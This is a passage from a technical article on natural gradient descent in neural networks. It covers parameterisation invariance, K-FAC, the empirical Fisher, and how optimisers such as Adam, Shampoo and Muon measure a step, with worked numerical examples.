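The two-weight network has a similar point at (0, 0). The weights (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give the function 0. At (0, 1), changing w₁ changes the slope, but at (0, 0) no small change in either weight affects the slope to first order. The natural gradient at (0, 0) is therefore zero, and training stops.

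Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that such cases are rare, in the sense that the affected functions form a set of measure zero within the smooth part of the model. In the two-weight network, the only such function is the one with slope 0, but training can still go wrong near it. At the weights (0.01, 0.01), with a target slope of 5 and η = 0.01, the natural gradient step should raise the slope by 0.05. Instead, the pseudo-inverse adds 2.5 to each weight, which raises the slope to 6.3.

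### Whether the invariance is special

Kristiadi and colleagues object that any metric gives invariant results if one converts it correctly. This follows from Martens's condition. If G becomes JᵀGJ whenever the parameterisation changes, the condition holds by construction, and the method is invariant for infinitely small steps.

This applies to ordinary gradient descent too. If the metric is the identity for p, it must be 0.0081 for z, and p then rises by 10η in both parameterisations. If the metric is the identity for z, it must be 123 for p, and p then rises by 0.081η in both. Each method is invariant, although the first takes a step 123 times as large. Even a damped Fisher matrix gives an invariant update if one converts the damping term too.

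On this view, the Fisher matrix has only a practical advantage. It is built from derivatives, so standard software automatically converts it to new parameters, as it does the Gauss–Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that future software could convert any metric. They advise choosing a metric for its other properties, such as statistical efficiency or guarantees about optimisation.

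In *Generalized Tangent Kernel*, Bai, Rosenberg and Xu (2025) use a generalised tangent kernel to construct a metric on function space for a fixed parameterisation. Under this metric, the ordinary gradient is as natural as the natural gradient. If the parameter is the log-odds, for instance, gradient descent is steepest descent under a metric that gives equal changes in log-odds equal lengths.

A metric obtained by converting the identity matrix from one set of parameters to another still depends on the original parameterisation. Two people can each compute the Fisher matrix from the model's predictions without comparing their parameters, and for small steps they will move the model in the same way. To agree on a converted identity matrix, they must first decide whose parameters to start from. Only a metric defined on functions avoids this choice.

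The two-weight network supports this reply. To reproduce gradient descent in this network, a metric on slopes must assign a small change s in slope the squared length s²/(w₁² + w₂²). This squared length is s²/37 at the weights (1, 6) and s²/13 at (2, 3), although the function is 6x at both, so no single metric on the available functions can reproduce gradient descent.

But a metric on functions is still a choice. At p = 0.1, a step under the Fisher metric raises p by 0.9η and a step under the L² metric on probabilities raises it by 10η, though neither metric is defined in terms of the parameters. Bai, Rosenberg and Xu (2022), in *A Geometric Understanding of Natural Gradient*, also point out a technical difficulty with the L² metric. If inputs vary continuously and the training set is finite, the ideal change under that metric would have to be infinitely tall at each training input and zero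 everywhere else, so it is not a valid function. Projecting it onto the model still gives the right formula, but they prefer Sobolev metrics of sufficiently high order, for which the ideal change exists.

The reply is also weaker for overparameterised networks, because a function-space metric computed on the training inputs does not fully determine the parameter step. The pseudo-inverse and damping both determine the rest using Euclidean length in some set of parameters. In the example with one training point, the choice of parameters changed the fall in f(3) from 2η to 2.98η.

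The reply also does not show that privileged parameters are bad for training. Weight normalisation helps gradient descent because gradient descent depends on the parameterisation, so a fully invariant method would gain nothing from weight normalisation.

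## Approximating the Fisher matrix in large networks

For a model with n parameters, the Fisher matrix has n² entries, and inverting it takes about n³ arithmetic operations. With a billion parameters, the matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, which fill 4 million terabytes at four bytes each, while the gradient fills 4 gigabytes. The inversion takes about 10²⁷ operations, or about 32,000 years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ per second, and the matrix changes as the parameters move. Shrestha (2023), in *Natural Gradient Methods*, gives the quadratic growth of the matrix as the main reason simpler gradient methods have stayed more popular.

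Practical methods leave out part of the Fisher matrix or stop before the solution is exact. With either choice, fewer reparameterisations usually leave the step unchanged.

### Solving for the step without forming the matrix

To take a step we need only the vector d that satisfies Fd = −∇h, scaled by the learning rate. The method of conjugate gradients finds d by repeated improvement, using only products of F with vectors. Martens shows how to compute such a product Fv from the formula F = average of JᵀF_R J:

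1. A forward pass through the linearised network gives Jv, the change in the outputs that v would cause.
2. Multiplying by F_R is easy for common output distributions.
3. An ordinary backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ.

In the two-weight network at (1, 6), with x = 1 and σ = 1, the vector v = (1, 0) changes the output by 6. The backward pass turns this change into (36, 6), the first column of F, without constructing F itself.

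Hessian-free optimisation works this way. It uses the whole matrix but normally stops after a limited number of iterations. For example, the model f(x) = a + bx with inputs −10 and 10 had a diagonal F with entries 1 and 100. If the gradient is (1, 1), the exact solution is −(1, 0.01). The first iteration gives about −(0.02, 0.02), which is an ordinary gradient descent step, and the second reaches the exact solution.

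A complete solution therefore has the natural gradient's invariance, while a single iteration has only gradient descent's. For any number of iterations in between, the step is a weighted sum of ∇h, F∇h, F²∇h and so on. These vectors transform differently under a change of parameterisation, so in general only rotations, reflections and shifts of the parameters leave the step unchanged.

Another way to avoid the n × n matrix is to exploit a small batch. If J now stacks the Jacobians of all N examples in the batch, each with one output, then

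(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The left side inverts an n × n matrix and the right side an N × N one. The smaller matrix, JJᵀ, is the tangent kernel on the batch. The identity is exact, so the only loss of invariance comes from the damping λ. However, J has N × n entries, which take up 640 gigabytes for 160 examples and a billion parameters. TENGraD, one of the methods in Shrestha's survey, reduces the memory needed by treating each layer separately.

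### K-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the Fisher matrix with a much smaller description of each layer. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* as an approximation that is neither diagonal nor low-rank. The storage it needs does not depend on how much data goes into the estimate, so it can average over many batches. They report that computing an update takes only several times as much computation as a plain stochastic gradient.

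The first simplification is to ignore all entries of F that link parameters in different layers. That leaves one block per layer, but the blocks are still large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights:

| What a method keeps for this layer | Numbers to store | Operations to invert, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| The full block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| K-FAC's two factors | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
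| The diagonal | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |

A billion parameters would fill about 60 such layers, so K-FAC would store about 2 billion numbers in place of 10¹⁸.

The two factors come from the form of the gradient in a linear layer. The layer computes z = Wa, where a is its input, with an extra entry of 1 so that W includes the biases. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to z, for a label drawn from the model. Since z_i = Σⱼ W_ij aⱼ, the derivative with respect to W_ij is g_i aⱼ. The Fisher entry that links W_ij to W_kl is therefore

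E[g_i aⱼ g_k a_l] = E[(aⱼa_l)(g_i g_k)].

K-FAC's second simplification is to treat the inputs and the output derivatives as statistically independent. The average of the product then becomes a product of averages,

E[aⱼa_l] E[g_i g_k] = A_jl G_ik,

with A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. The block is the Kronecker product A ⊗ G, a large matrix made of copies of G, each multiplied by one entry of A. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, so nobody has to build the large matrix. If ∇_W h is the loss gradient arranged in the same shape as W, the step is

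−η G⁻¹(∇_W h)A⁻¹.

A layer with one input x and two outputs, each with a bias, has four parameters, so F has 16 entries, while A and G are both 2 × 2. Suppose x is 9 or 11 equally often. Since a = (1, x), the matrix A has rows (1, 10) and (10, 101), and A⁻¹ has rows (101, −10) and (−10, 1). Suppose the outputs are the means of independent Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 2. Then G is diagonal with entries 1 and ¼.

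If both outputs are right at x = 9 and too high by 1 at x = 11, the loss gradient ∇_W h has rows (0.5, 5.5) and (0.125, 1.375). Multiplying by G⁻¹ removes the effect of the different standard deviations, which makes the rows equal. Multiplying by A⁻¹ then turns each row into (−4.5, 0.5). The step raises each bias by 4.5η and lowers each slope by 0.5η, so the predictions at x = 11 fall by η and those at x = 9 do not change.

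This is exactly the natural gradient step, because the layer stands alone and G is the same for every input. Neither condition holds in general. Suppose a classifier has log-odds wx, with a single weight w = log 3 and inputs 1 and 3. The probabilities of the positive class are 0.75 and 0.96, so the average of g² for each input, p(1 − p), is 0.188 and 0.034. The true Fisher information is the average of x²p(1 − p), or 0.249. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of x², which is 5, by the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.111, and gets 0.555. This estimate is too high because the larger input has the smaller average g², and it makes the K-FAC step less than half as long as the natural gradient step.

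Ignoring the links between layers has the opposite effect in the two-weight network. At (1, 6), with x = 1 and a prediction that is too high by 1, the gradient is (6, 1) and the two blocks are 36 and 1. The step is −η(1/6, 1), which lowers the slope by about 2η. The natural gradient lowers it by only η. The difference arises because each layer's update is computed as if the other layer were fixed, so each update makes the whole correction.

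The result at (2, 3) is again 2η. The step is too long but, unlike a gradient step, it is the same for both sets of weights.

### Which changes K-FAC ignores

Luk and Grosse (2018), in *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient*, explain this invariance and show how far it extends. One can transform a layer's input a to Ωa and write its output z as Φz′, where Ω and Φ are invertible matrices, provided one adjusts the weights and activation functions so that the network computes the same function. Then W = ΦW′Ω, and the chain rule gives

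- A′ = ΩAΩᵀ
- G′ = ΦᵀGΦ
- ∇_W′ h = Φᵀ(∇_W h)Ωᵀ.

In the product G′⁻¹(∇_W′ h)A′⁻¹, the transposed matrices cancel, leaving Φ⁻¹G⁻¹(∇_W h)A⁻¹Ω⁻¹. Converting this step back to W multiplies it by Φ on the left and Ω on the right, which cancels Φ⁻¹ and Ω⁻¹ and leaves the original K-FAC step. Shifts cancel too, because W includes the biases.

As with the exact natural gradient, the equality holds for steps of any size because the change of weights is affine. The invariance covers several standard tricks for making networks easier to train, such as centring the activations, rescaling them, or whitening them (mixing them so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance one). It also covers replacing the logistic activation function ρ with tanh, because tanh(x) = 2ρ(2x) − 1.

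Even for small steps, K-FAC is not invariant to every smooth reparameterisation of the weights. It is not invariant to storing the weights as logarithms, or to arbitrarily reordering the entries of a weight matrix, because reordering them would break the layer's structure of inputs and outputs. The usual damping also removes the exact invariance that K-FAC otherwise has, as it does elsewhere.

Luk and Grosse also construct a metric on the weights for which the K-FAC step is the exact natural gradient, so the invariance follows from the definition of the metric. They extend the argument to convolutional and recurrent networks. The metric still isn't the Fisher metric, as the errors in the examples above show.

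K-FAC has many variants. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) relates the main ones to the curvature matrices they approximate, so that programmers can test their code against known results. Shrestha's survey describes one variant, EKFAC, which keeps the axes that the two factors define but corrects the scale along each with a diagonal matrix.

### Recent ways to avoid the inverse

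The simplest way to reduce computation is to reuse an old Fisher matrix. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (2026) keeps the same Kronecker-factored Fisher matrix for several steps, under the name "lazy Fisher". This spreads the computation of the inverse over those steps, but the matrix becomes out of date as the parameters change. In the running example, the Fisher information for the log-odds falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9, so reusing the first value at the second point makes the step 2.8 times too short. With a reused matrix, the step also depends on the choice of parameters. If the parameter is p itself, the two values are 4 and 11.1, and reusing the first makes the step 2.8 times too long.

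Other methods keep a running estimate P of the inverse. When a new gradient s of the log-probability arrives and adds ssᵀ to the Fisher estimate, the new inverse is

P − (Ps)(Ps)ᵀ/(1 + sᵀPs).

For example, if the estimate is 1 and s = 2, the new estimate is 5, and the formula gives 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The update takes about n² operations instead of n³, which for 10,000 parameters is 10⁸ instead of 10¹². The idea goes back to work by Amari and colleagues around 2000.

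Draca, Matsubara and Tran (2026), in *Inversion-Free Natural Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds*, extend the inversion-free method to parameters that lie on curved spaces. Using such a space can remove symmetries before training starts. For example, many pairs of vectors describe the same plane. If a model depends only on the plane, treating the plane itself as the parameter removes the redundant directions and can make F better behaved. The method's running estimate averages over past gradients, so it is less noisy than an estimate from one batch. Draca and colleagues tested the method on statistical models such as reduced-rank logistic regression. Storing n² entries is still infeasible at a billion parameters. Their limited-memory version reduces storage by keeping only a low-rank description of the inverse.

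*Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (Dufort-Labbé, Bacon and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the missing links between layers. It rewrites the exact step as a linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, with layers treated as time steps. Each layer's activations change through changes passed on from the previous layer and changes in the layer's own weights. For the Fisher metric, the penalty applies only to the change that reaches the output. Solving this problem exactly gives the full natural gradient step, and the computation scales with the sum of the cubes of the layer sizes instead of the cube of their sum. With 60 equal layers, that is 3,600 times less computation, but still far too much for a billion parameters.

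The practical version of layerwise LQR restricts the step to −U∇h, where U has a separate, simple block for each layer. It chooses U by minimising the exact quadratic objective, which includes the interactions between layers, and then reuses U for several steps. K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix and then inverts the approximation, while layerwise LQR approximates only the inverse.

In the two-weight network at (1, 6), a diagonal U with entries u₁ and u₂ lowers the slope by about (36u₁ + u₂)η. K-FAC uses u₁ = 1/36 and u₂ = 1, which gives 2η. A learned U instead makes the correct change of η, because the quadratic objective is lowest when 36u₁ + u₂ = 1, for example at u₁ = 1/72 and u₂ = 1/2. Many pairs satisfy this condition, and the choice among them can depend on the parameterisation. Unlike Draca and colleagues, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested their method on fairly large networks,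 including a 50-layer image classifier and a transformer for translation.

### Diagonal approximations

A diagonal method keeps only the n diagonal entries of F and divides each derivative by the corresponding entry, so it ignores every interaction between parameters. LeCun and colleagues used such methods in neural networks as early as the 1980s, and Martens notes that random sampling can efficiently estimate the diagonal of the true Fisher matrix.

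Rescaling individual parameters, such as by changing minutes to seconds, does not affect an undamped diagonal step, but mixing parameters does. For the first output of the layer above, x is 9 or 11 and the prediction is wrong only at x = 11. The gradient with respect to the bias and slope is (0.5, 5.5), and the diagonal entries are 1 and 101, so the diagonal step is −η(0.5, 0.054). This step lowers the wrong prediction by 1.10η and the correct one by 0.99η, whereas the natural gradient would leave the correct one unchanged.

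If we subtract 10 from the input, x becomes −1 or 1. The model can represent the same lines as before, but F is now the identity, so the diagonal method takes exactly the natural gradient step. Luk and Grosse describe this sensitivity to recentring as a standard weakness of diagonal methods. A method by Yann Ollivier removes the sensitivity to shifts and rescalings of individual inputs, but not to whitening, which also mixes the inputs together.

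### The empirical Fisher

All these methods need an estimate of F, and F is an average over labels drawn from the model. The empirical Fisher uses the training labels instead:

F̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ)ᵀ.

The empirical Fisher is convenient because backpropagation already computes the gradients it uses during training. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) points out that it is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix from data, because it uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model. Drawing a single label per example from the model gives an unbiased estimate. The paper notes that this takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher, although during training it needs a separate backward pass.

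People often overlook the substitution. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026), for example, calls its matrix a diagonal Fisher approximation, but its formula averages squared gradients over labelled pairs from the data, which gives the diagonal of F̄. Statisticians add to the confusion by using "empirical Fisher" for the matrix computed with real inputs and labels sampled from the model.

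The most obvious fault of F̄ is the size of the step it produces. Martens gives an example with one parameter, where the prediction is θ, the target is 0 and the loss is ½θ². The gradient is θ and the Fisher information is 1, so the natural gradient step multiplies θ by 1 − η. But F̄ is θ², so its step subtracts η/θ, which grows in magnitude as θ approaches the minimum at 0. With η = 0.1, this takes θ from 1 to 0.9, which is sensible, but from 0.1 to −0.9 and from 0.01 to about −10.

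With several examples, the direction goes wrong too. Suppose the linear model with inputs −1 and 1 predicts 1 too much on the first example and 0.1 too much on the second. With η = 0.1, the steps have these effects:

| Matrix | Change in first prediction | Change in second prediction | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0.9 and 0.09 |
| Empirical Fisher | −0.1 | −1 | 0.9 and −0.9 |

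The empirical Fisher moves the nearly correct prediction ten times as far as the bad one. In *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain that, to first order and with little damping, an empirical Fisher step reduces the loss on every example by the same amount. If an example has almost no loss left, its prediction must therefore change a lot.

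Kunstner and colleagues tested the empirical Fisher on small regression and classification problems, using full batches and damping. On Boston house-price data, the empirical Fisher step sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. On breast-cancer data, the direction was right but the step sizes led to poor progress. On a third data set, a1a, the approximation worked well.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that F̄ approaches F near a minimum, as its defenders commonly claim, only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data to find it. High accuracy does not guarantee a good approximation. In their logistic-regression examples, F̄ approximated F well only for the model that satisfied the assumptions, which classified 73% of cases correctly, while the models that violated them classified at least 85% correctly. An overparameterised network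 also fails the data requirement, because it can fit every training label. The individual gradients and F̄ then approach zero, while the curvature of the loss generally does not.

Another defence of F̄ is that it is a Gauss–Newton matrix. This is true if we treat the probability of the correct label as the network's output, and it explains why both matrices were 100 in the running example at p = 0.1. But the Gauss–Newton matrix approximates the Hessian well when the slope of the loss with respect to the output is close to zero, because that slope multiplies the part of the Hessian that the matrix leaves out. The slope of −log p is −1/p, which is still −1 at p = 1, so with this choice of output even a perfect fit does not make the approximation accurate.

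A change of parameters does not cure these faults, because small undamped steps with the full empirical Fisher are invariant.

### Correcting the empirical Fisher

Wu and colleagues' improved empirical Fisher (iEF) corrects the scale of each example separately by dividing its contribution to F̄ by ‖∇L‖², the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the network's outputs. The step then reduces the loss on each example in proportion to ‖∇L‖², so the reduction is small for examples that the model already fits.

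For squared error with one output, ∇L is the prediction error r, and an example contributes r²JᵀJ to the empirical Fisher. Dividing by r² leaves JᵀJ, which is the example's contribution to the Fisher matrix when σ = 1. In the table above, iEF would therefore give the same result as the Fisher matrix.

For classifiers, the correction is only partial. With a single log-odds output, each example again contributes JᵀJ to iEF, but p(1 − p)JᵀJ to the Fisher matrix, so iEF does not share the Fisher matrix's lower weighting of examples the model classifies confidently. It measures changes in the log-odds by their Euclidean length rather than by KL divergence.

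To compare approximations in models too large for the exact natural gradient, Wu and colleagues use the indicator

γ(d) = √(dᵀFd)/|dᵀ∇h|.

This is the length of the step in function space divided by the predicted loss reduction, and computing it requires only one product with F. Rescaling d does not change γ, and the natural gradient direction minimises γ.

They applied it to 15 fine-tuning tasks, including LoRA and prompt tuning, which trains only a short sequence of vectors added to the input. At most stages of training, the empirical Fisher direction was further from the natural gradient than the ordinary gradient was. The Fisher estimate with one sampled label per example did better, and iEF did best. Both the empirical Fisher and the sampled estimate got worse as the individual gradients became more unequal in size, as the explanation above predicts for the empirical Fisher.

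The same order appeared when they trained with each method. The scores below are averages on test data, where GLUE is a set of language tasks:

| Task | AdamW or Adafactor | SGD | Empirical Fisher | Sampled Fisher | iEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, prompt tuning | 77.1 | 67.4 | 48.1 | 69.7 | 79.3 |
| GLUE, LoRA | 80.1 | 77.3 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100 images, LoRA | 93.9 | 91.3 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

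The comparison somewhat disadvantages the two other Fisher methods because all three used almost no damping. Wu and colleagues found that with the best damping, the sampled Fisher came about as close to the natural gradient as iEF did. But the best damping value changed greatly between tasks and during training, while iEF worked well with any value near zero. The exact versions of these methods need a lot of memory, so most of the tests trained only a small number of parameters.

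### Whether Adam is a natural-gradient method

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. Apart from small corrections, its step is −ηm/√v. Kingma and Ba, who proposed Adam, described v as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and many later papers repeat this description.

Adam only weakly resembles natural gradient descent. It rescales each parameter separately, so it depends on the choice of axes, and it uses the training labels, so v is at best related to the empirical Fisher F̄. Even that relation is loose, because Adam squares the average gradient of a batch, while F̄ averages the squares of individual gradients. For two examples with derivatives 1 and −1, Adam's calculation gives 0 and the empirical Fisher is 1.

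The square root makes the largest difference. When the gradient is steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so Adam moves each parameter by about η regardless of the derivative's size. Kunstner and colleagues observe that this avoids the exploding steps of the empirical Fisher but takes Adam further from the natural gradient. In Martens's example with loss ½θ², if we ignore the running averages, each step has size η and points toward the minimum. A fixed η = 0.1 then sends θ back and forth between 0.05 and −0.05 forever.

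The square root in Adam's update also removes an invariance to changes of units that other diagonal methods have. Changing minutes to seconds made a gradient step 3,600 times as large in the original units, but it has no effect on a step that divides by the diagonal of F. Adam's step becomes 60 times as large, because the new weight still moves by about η and one new unit equals 60 old ones. By this test, Adam lies halfway between gradient descent and a diagonal natural-gradient method.

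There are theoretical arguments for and against the square root. It was important in proving a guarantee for AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam. Martens points to a similar method without the root, for which Hazan and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions about the loss. Neither result covers all of a neural network's training.

If Adam does not approximate the natural gradient, it may work because squared gradients measure noise. Kunstner and colleagues suggest this explanation but say it needs more study. A derivative's average square equals its squared mean plus its variance. Suppose two parameters both have a mean derivative of 1, one without noise and the other with a standard deviation of 10. Dividing by the root of the average square gives mean steps of η and about 0.1η, so the method takes smaller steps on average where the gradient is noisier. The true Fisher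 matrix does not contain this information, since it does not use the training labels.

In *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, Paka-Hegde (2026) tried to measure the gap directly by computing the indicator γ on four small problems with at most 692 parameters. For Adam, γ rose from about 0.2 to about 1,000 in a well-conditioned linear regression, and from about 3 to about 1,000 in a small neural network. Paka-Hegde interprets this rise as a growing departure from the natural gradient, on the grounds that γ = 0 means perfect alignment.

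But γ cannot reach zero. Its minimum, which the natural gradient attains, is

1/√(∇hᵀF⁻¹∇h),

and this grows without limit as the gradient shrinks. In Martens's example, every step towards the minimum points along the natural gradient, yet γ = 1/|θ| rises from 1 to 1,000 as θ falls from 1 to 0.001. Much of the rise could therefore come from successful training. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing different steps at the same parameters, where the minimum is the same for all of them. Dividing Adam's γ by that of the natural gradient at each point would give 1 for perfect alignment and would show how far the two directions actually differ.

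## How Shampoo, Muon and width-dependent learning rates measure a step

Like K-FAC, the optimisers that now compete with Adam for training large language models treat each weight matrix as a whole. The best known are Shampoo, SOAP and Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested SOAP and Muon on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and the developers of Kimi K2 used Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters. In simplified form, each method is steepest descent with its own measure of how far a weight matrix has moved.

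### Shampoo and SOAP

Let G now stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to one weight matrix W, arranged in the same shape as W. Shampoo keeps running averages of two products, L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, and takes the step

−η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4).

A power of L has the same eigenvectors as L, with each eigenvalue raised to that power. The step is therefore shorter in directions where past gradients were large.

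L and R are the same size as K-FAC's two factors, but they use the training labels. Qiu, Chen and colleagues note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that one can interpret Shampoo as a Kronecker-factored approximation of the empirical Fisher, and that later work got better results with the exponent −1/2. They also describe two common modifications. Blocking splits W into smaller matrices and treats each separately, which saves computation. Grafting keeps the direction of Shampoo's step but takes its length from another optimiser, usually Adam.

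Suppose the gradient G has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. GGᵀ and GᵀG are equal, and have the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 9 and 1. If L and R come from this gradient alone, multiplying G by L^(−1/4) and R^(−1/4) divides the eigenvalue 3 by √9 = 3 and leaves the other unchanged. Both eigenvalues are then 1, so the step is −η times the identity matrix. If the exponents were −1/2 instead, the eigenvalues would be 1/3 and 1, and the step would be smallest along (1, 1), where the gradient is largest.

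SOAP runs Adam in Shampoo's eigenbasis. It rotates G into the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of L and R, applies Adam to each entry, and rotates the result back. If the eigenvectors are the original axes, SOAP is the same as Adam. In the example, the rotated gradient is diagonal with entries 3 and 1. Adam without its running averages keeps only the sign of each entry, so both become 1, and rotating back gives the identity matrix again. Without the rotation, Adam would move all four weights by the same amount.

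Khona and colleagues found that SOAP became unstable with very large batches because its preconditioner lagged behind the gradients. They removed the spikes in the loss by updating the eigenvectors at every step and estimating L and R with a method based on KL divergence.

### Muon

Muon reaches a similar result without storing L and R. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of V. S is diagonal, and its non-negative entries are the singular values. Each is the factor by which G stretches the matching column of V. Muon replaces S with the identity matrix and takes the step

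−ηUVᵀ.

In practice G is a running average of gradients. In the example, the singular values are 3 and 1 and U equals V, so the step is again −η times the identity. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that Shampoo with exponent −1/4 gives −ηUVᵀ for any gradient if L and R do not average over past steps.

Computing the decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with about five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplication. It first scales G so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. In a common version, each round then turns a singular value s into

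3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

without changing U or V. In the example, the scaled singular values are 0.95 and 0.32, and after five rounds they are 0.75 and 1.13. A singular value of 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) identifies these very small singular values as the main limitation of the approximation. Greater accuracy may not matter much, though. When Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026), in *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature*, added further iterations that brought every singular value to 1, the final loss of a small language model changed by no more than the noise between runs.

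### Steepest descent under other norms

The ordinary gradient step minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty on the step's squared Euclidean length. For a matrix, that length is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Bernstein and Newhouse replace the Frobenius norm with other norms and keep the rest of the calculation. The step then subtracts a multiple of D, the matrix of norm 1 that gives the largest predicted fall in the loss. Subtracting D itself gives a predicted fall equal to the sum of the products of the matching entries of D and the gradient G.

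If the norm is the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, that matrix is UVᵀ (with a minus sign for descent). To see this, write the predicted fall as

s₁u₁ᵀDv₁ + s₂u₂ᵀDv₂ + …,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V. If the largest singular value of D is 1, no factor uᵢᵀDvᵢ can exceed 1, so the fall is at most s₁ + s₂ + …. With D = UVᵀ every factor is exactly 1, and the fall reaches this limit. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) gives the same proof in terms of dual norms.

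For the matrix G with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the predicted falls are:

| Direction | Largest singular value 1 | Frobenius norm 1 | Largest entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, G | 3.33 | 3.16 | 5 |
| Sign-like Adam, every entry 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Muon, the identity | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |

Each method chooses the step that gives the largest first-order decrease in the loss among steps of the same size, measured in its own norm. Gradient descent uses the Frobenius norm, and Adam, when it behaves like sign descent, uses the largest absolute entry. The spectral norm and the largest-entry norm are not metrics in the sense used so far, because their squares are not quadratic forms.

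Li and Hong (2025) point out in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon and Further* that the exact solution of the penalised problem is Muon's step multiplied by the sum of the gradient's singular values. In the example, the exact step is −4η times the identity. The exact step shrinks with the gradient, but Muon's step keeps its length, so Muon's learning rate has to fall towards the end of training.

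The spectral norm is a reasonable measure because it limits how far a layer's output can move. If the largest singular value of a step is η, the output Wx changes by at most η times the length of x, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) notes. Bernstein and Newhouse turn this into a guarantee for a linear model with squared error, d_in inputs and d_out outputs. If every input vector has length √d_in, the loss after a step D is at most

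the linear approximation + ½(d_in/d_out)‖D‖²,

where ‖D‖ is the spectral norm. Steepest descent under this norm minimises the upper bound. For deeper networks, the corresponding bounds need more complicated arguments.

This brings Muon closer than gradient descent to measuring a step in function space, but only one layer at a time. The spectral norm measures the largest change an update can make to a layer's output for any input of a given length, even if the data contain nothing like that input, and it doesn't account for what later layers do with the output. The Fisher matrix measures the change in the final prediction, averaged over actual inputs. *Blog: Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes Muon as matrix-aware but not second-order, because it doesn't estimate curvature.

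Sengupta and colleagues tested whether Muon's equal steps suit the curvature of the loss in a 124-million-parameter language model. Partway through training, the eight directions with the largest singular values in each matrix had 29 times the curvature of the next 24 but only nine times the gradient. Equal steps were therefore too long in those eight directions relative to the next 24. Shortening them during the last quarter of training lowered the final loss from 3.918 to 3.906.

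### Multiplying a weight matrix by a constant

One of the simplest ways to test whether an optimiser depends on the parameterisation is to change the scale, setting W = cW′ for a fixed number c and training W′ with learning rate η. The earlier change from minutes to seconds was the case c = 60, and it made a gradient descent step 60² times as large and an Adam step 60 times as large.

Muon behaves like Adam here. The gradient with respect to W′ is cG, which has the same U and V as G if c is positive, so W′ changes by −ηUVᵀ. W changes by c times as much, which is −ηcUVᵀ. Undamped Gauss–Newton meets Martens's condition for invariance, so c doesn't affect its step. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models.

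| Method, without damping | Change in W scales as | Factor if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent; exact spectral steepest descent | c² | 100 |
| Muon; sign-like Adam; SOAP; Shampoo with exponent −1/4 | c | 10 |
| Gauss–Newton; Shampoo with exponent −1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The two versions of Shampoo differ because L and R both grow by a factor of c². With the exponent −1/4, their powers together contribute 1/c, which cancels the factor c in the gradient and leaves the step in W′ unchanged. With −1/2 they contribute 1/c², so the step in W′ shrinks by a factor of c. Converting to W multiplies the step by c, so only the −1/2 version gives a step in W that doesn't depend on c. Grafting to Adam's length or adding damping brings the dependence back. For Gauss–Newton, training W′ with damping λ is equivalent to training W with damping λ/c².

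Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves a general version of this result. If the update to a matrix depends only on that matrix's own gradients, its effect is independent of c only if dividing the gradients by c multiplies the update by c. Gradient descent instead divides the update by c, while Adam, Lion (an optimiser that uses only signs) and the original Shampoo leave its size unchanged. According to Kim's title, no standard optimiser meets the condition, but undamped Shampoo with the exponent −1/2 does.

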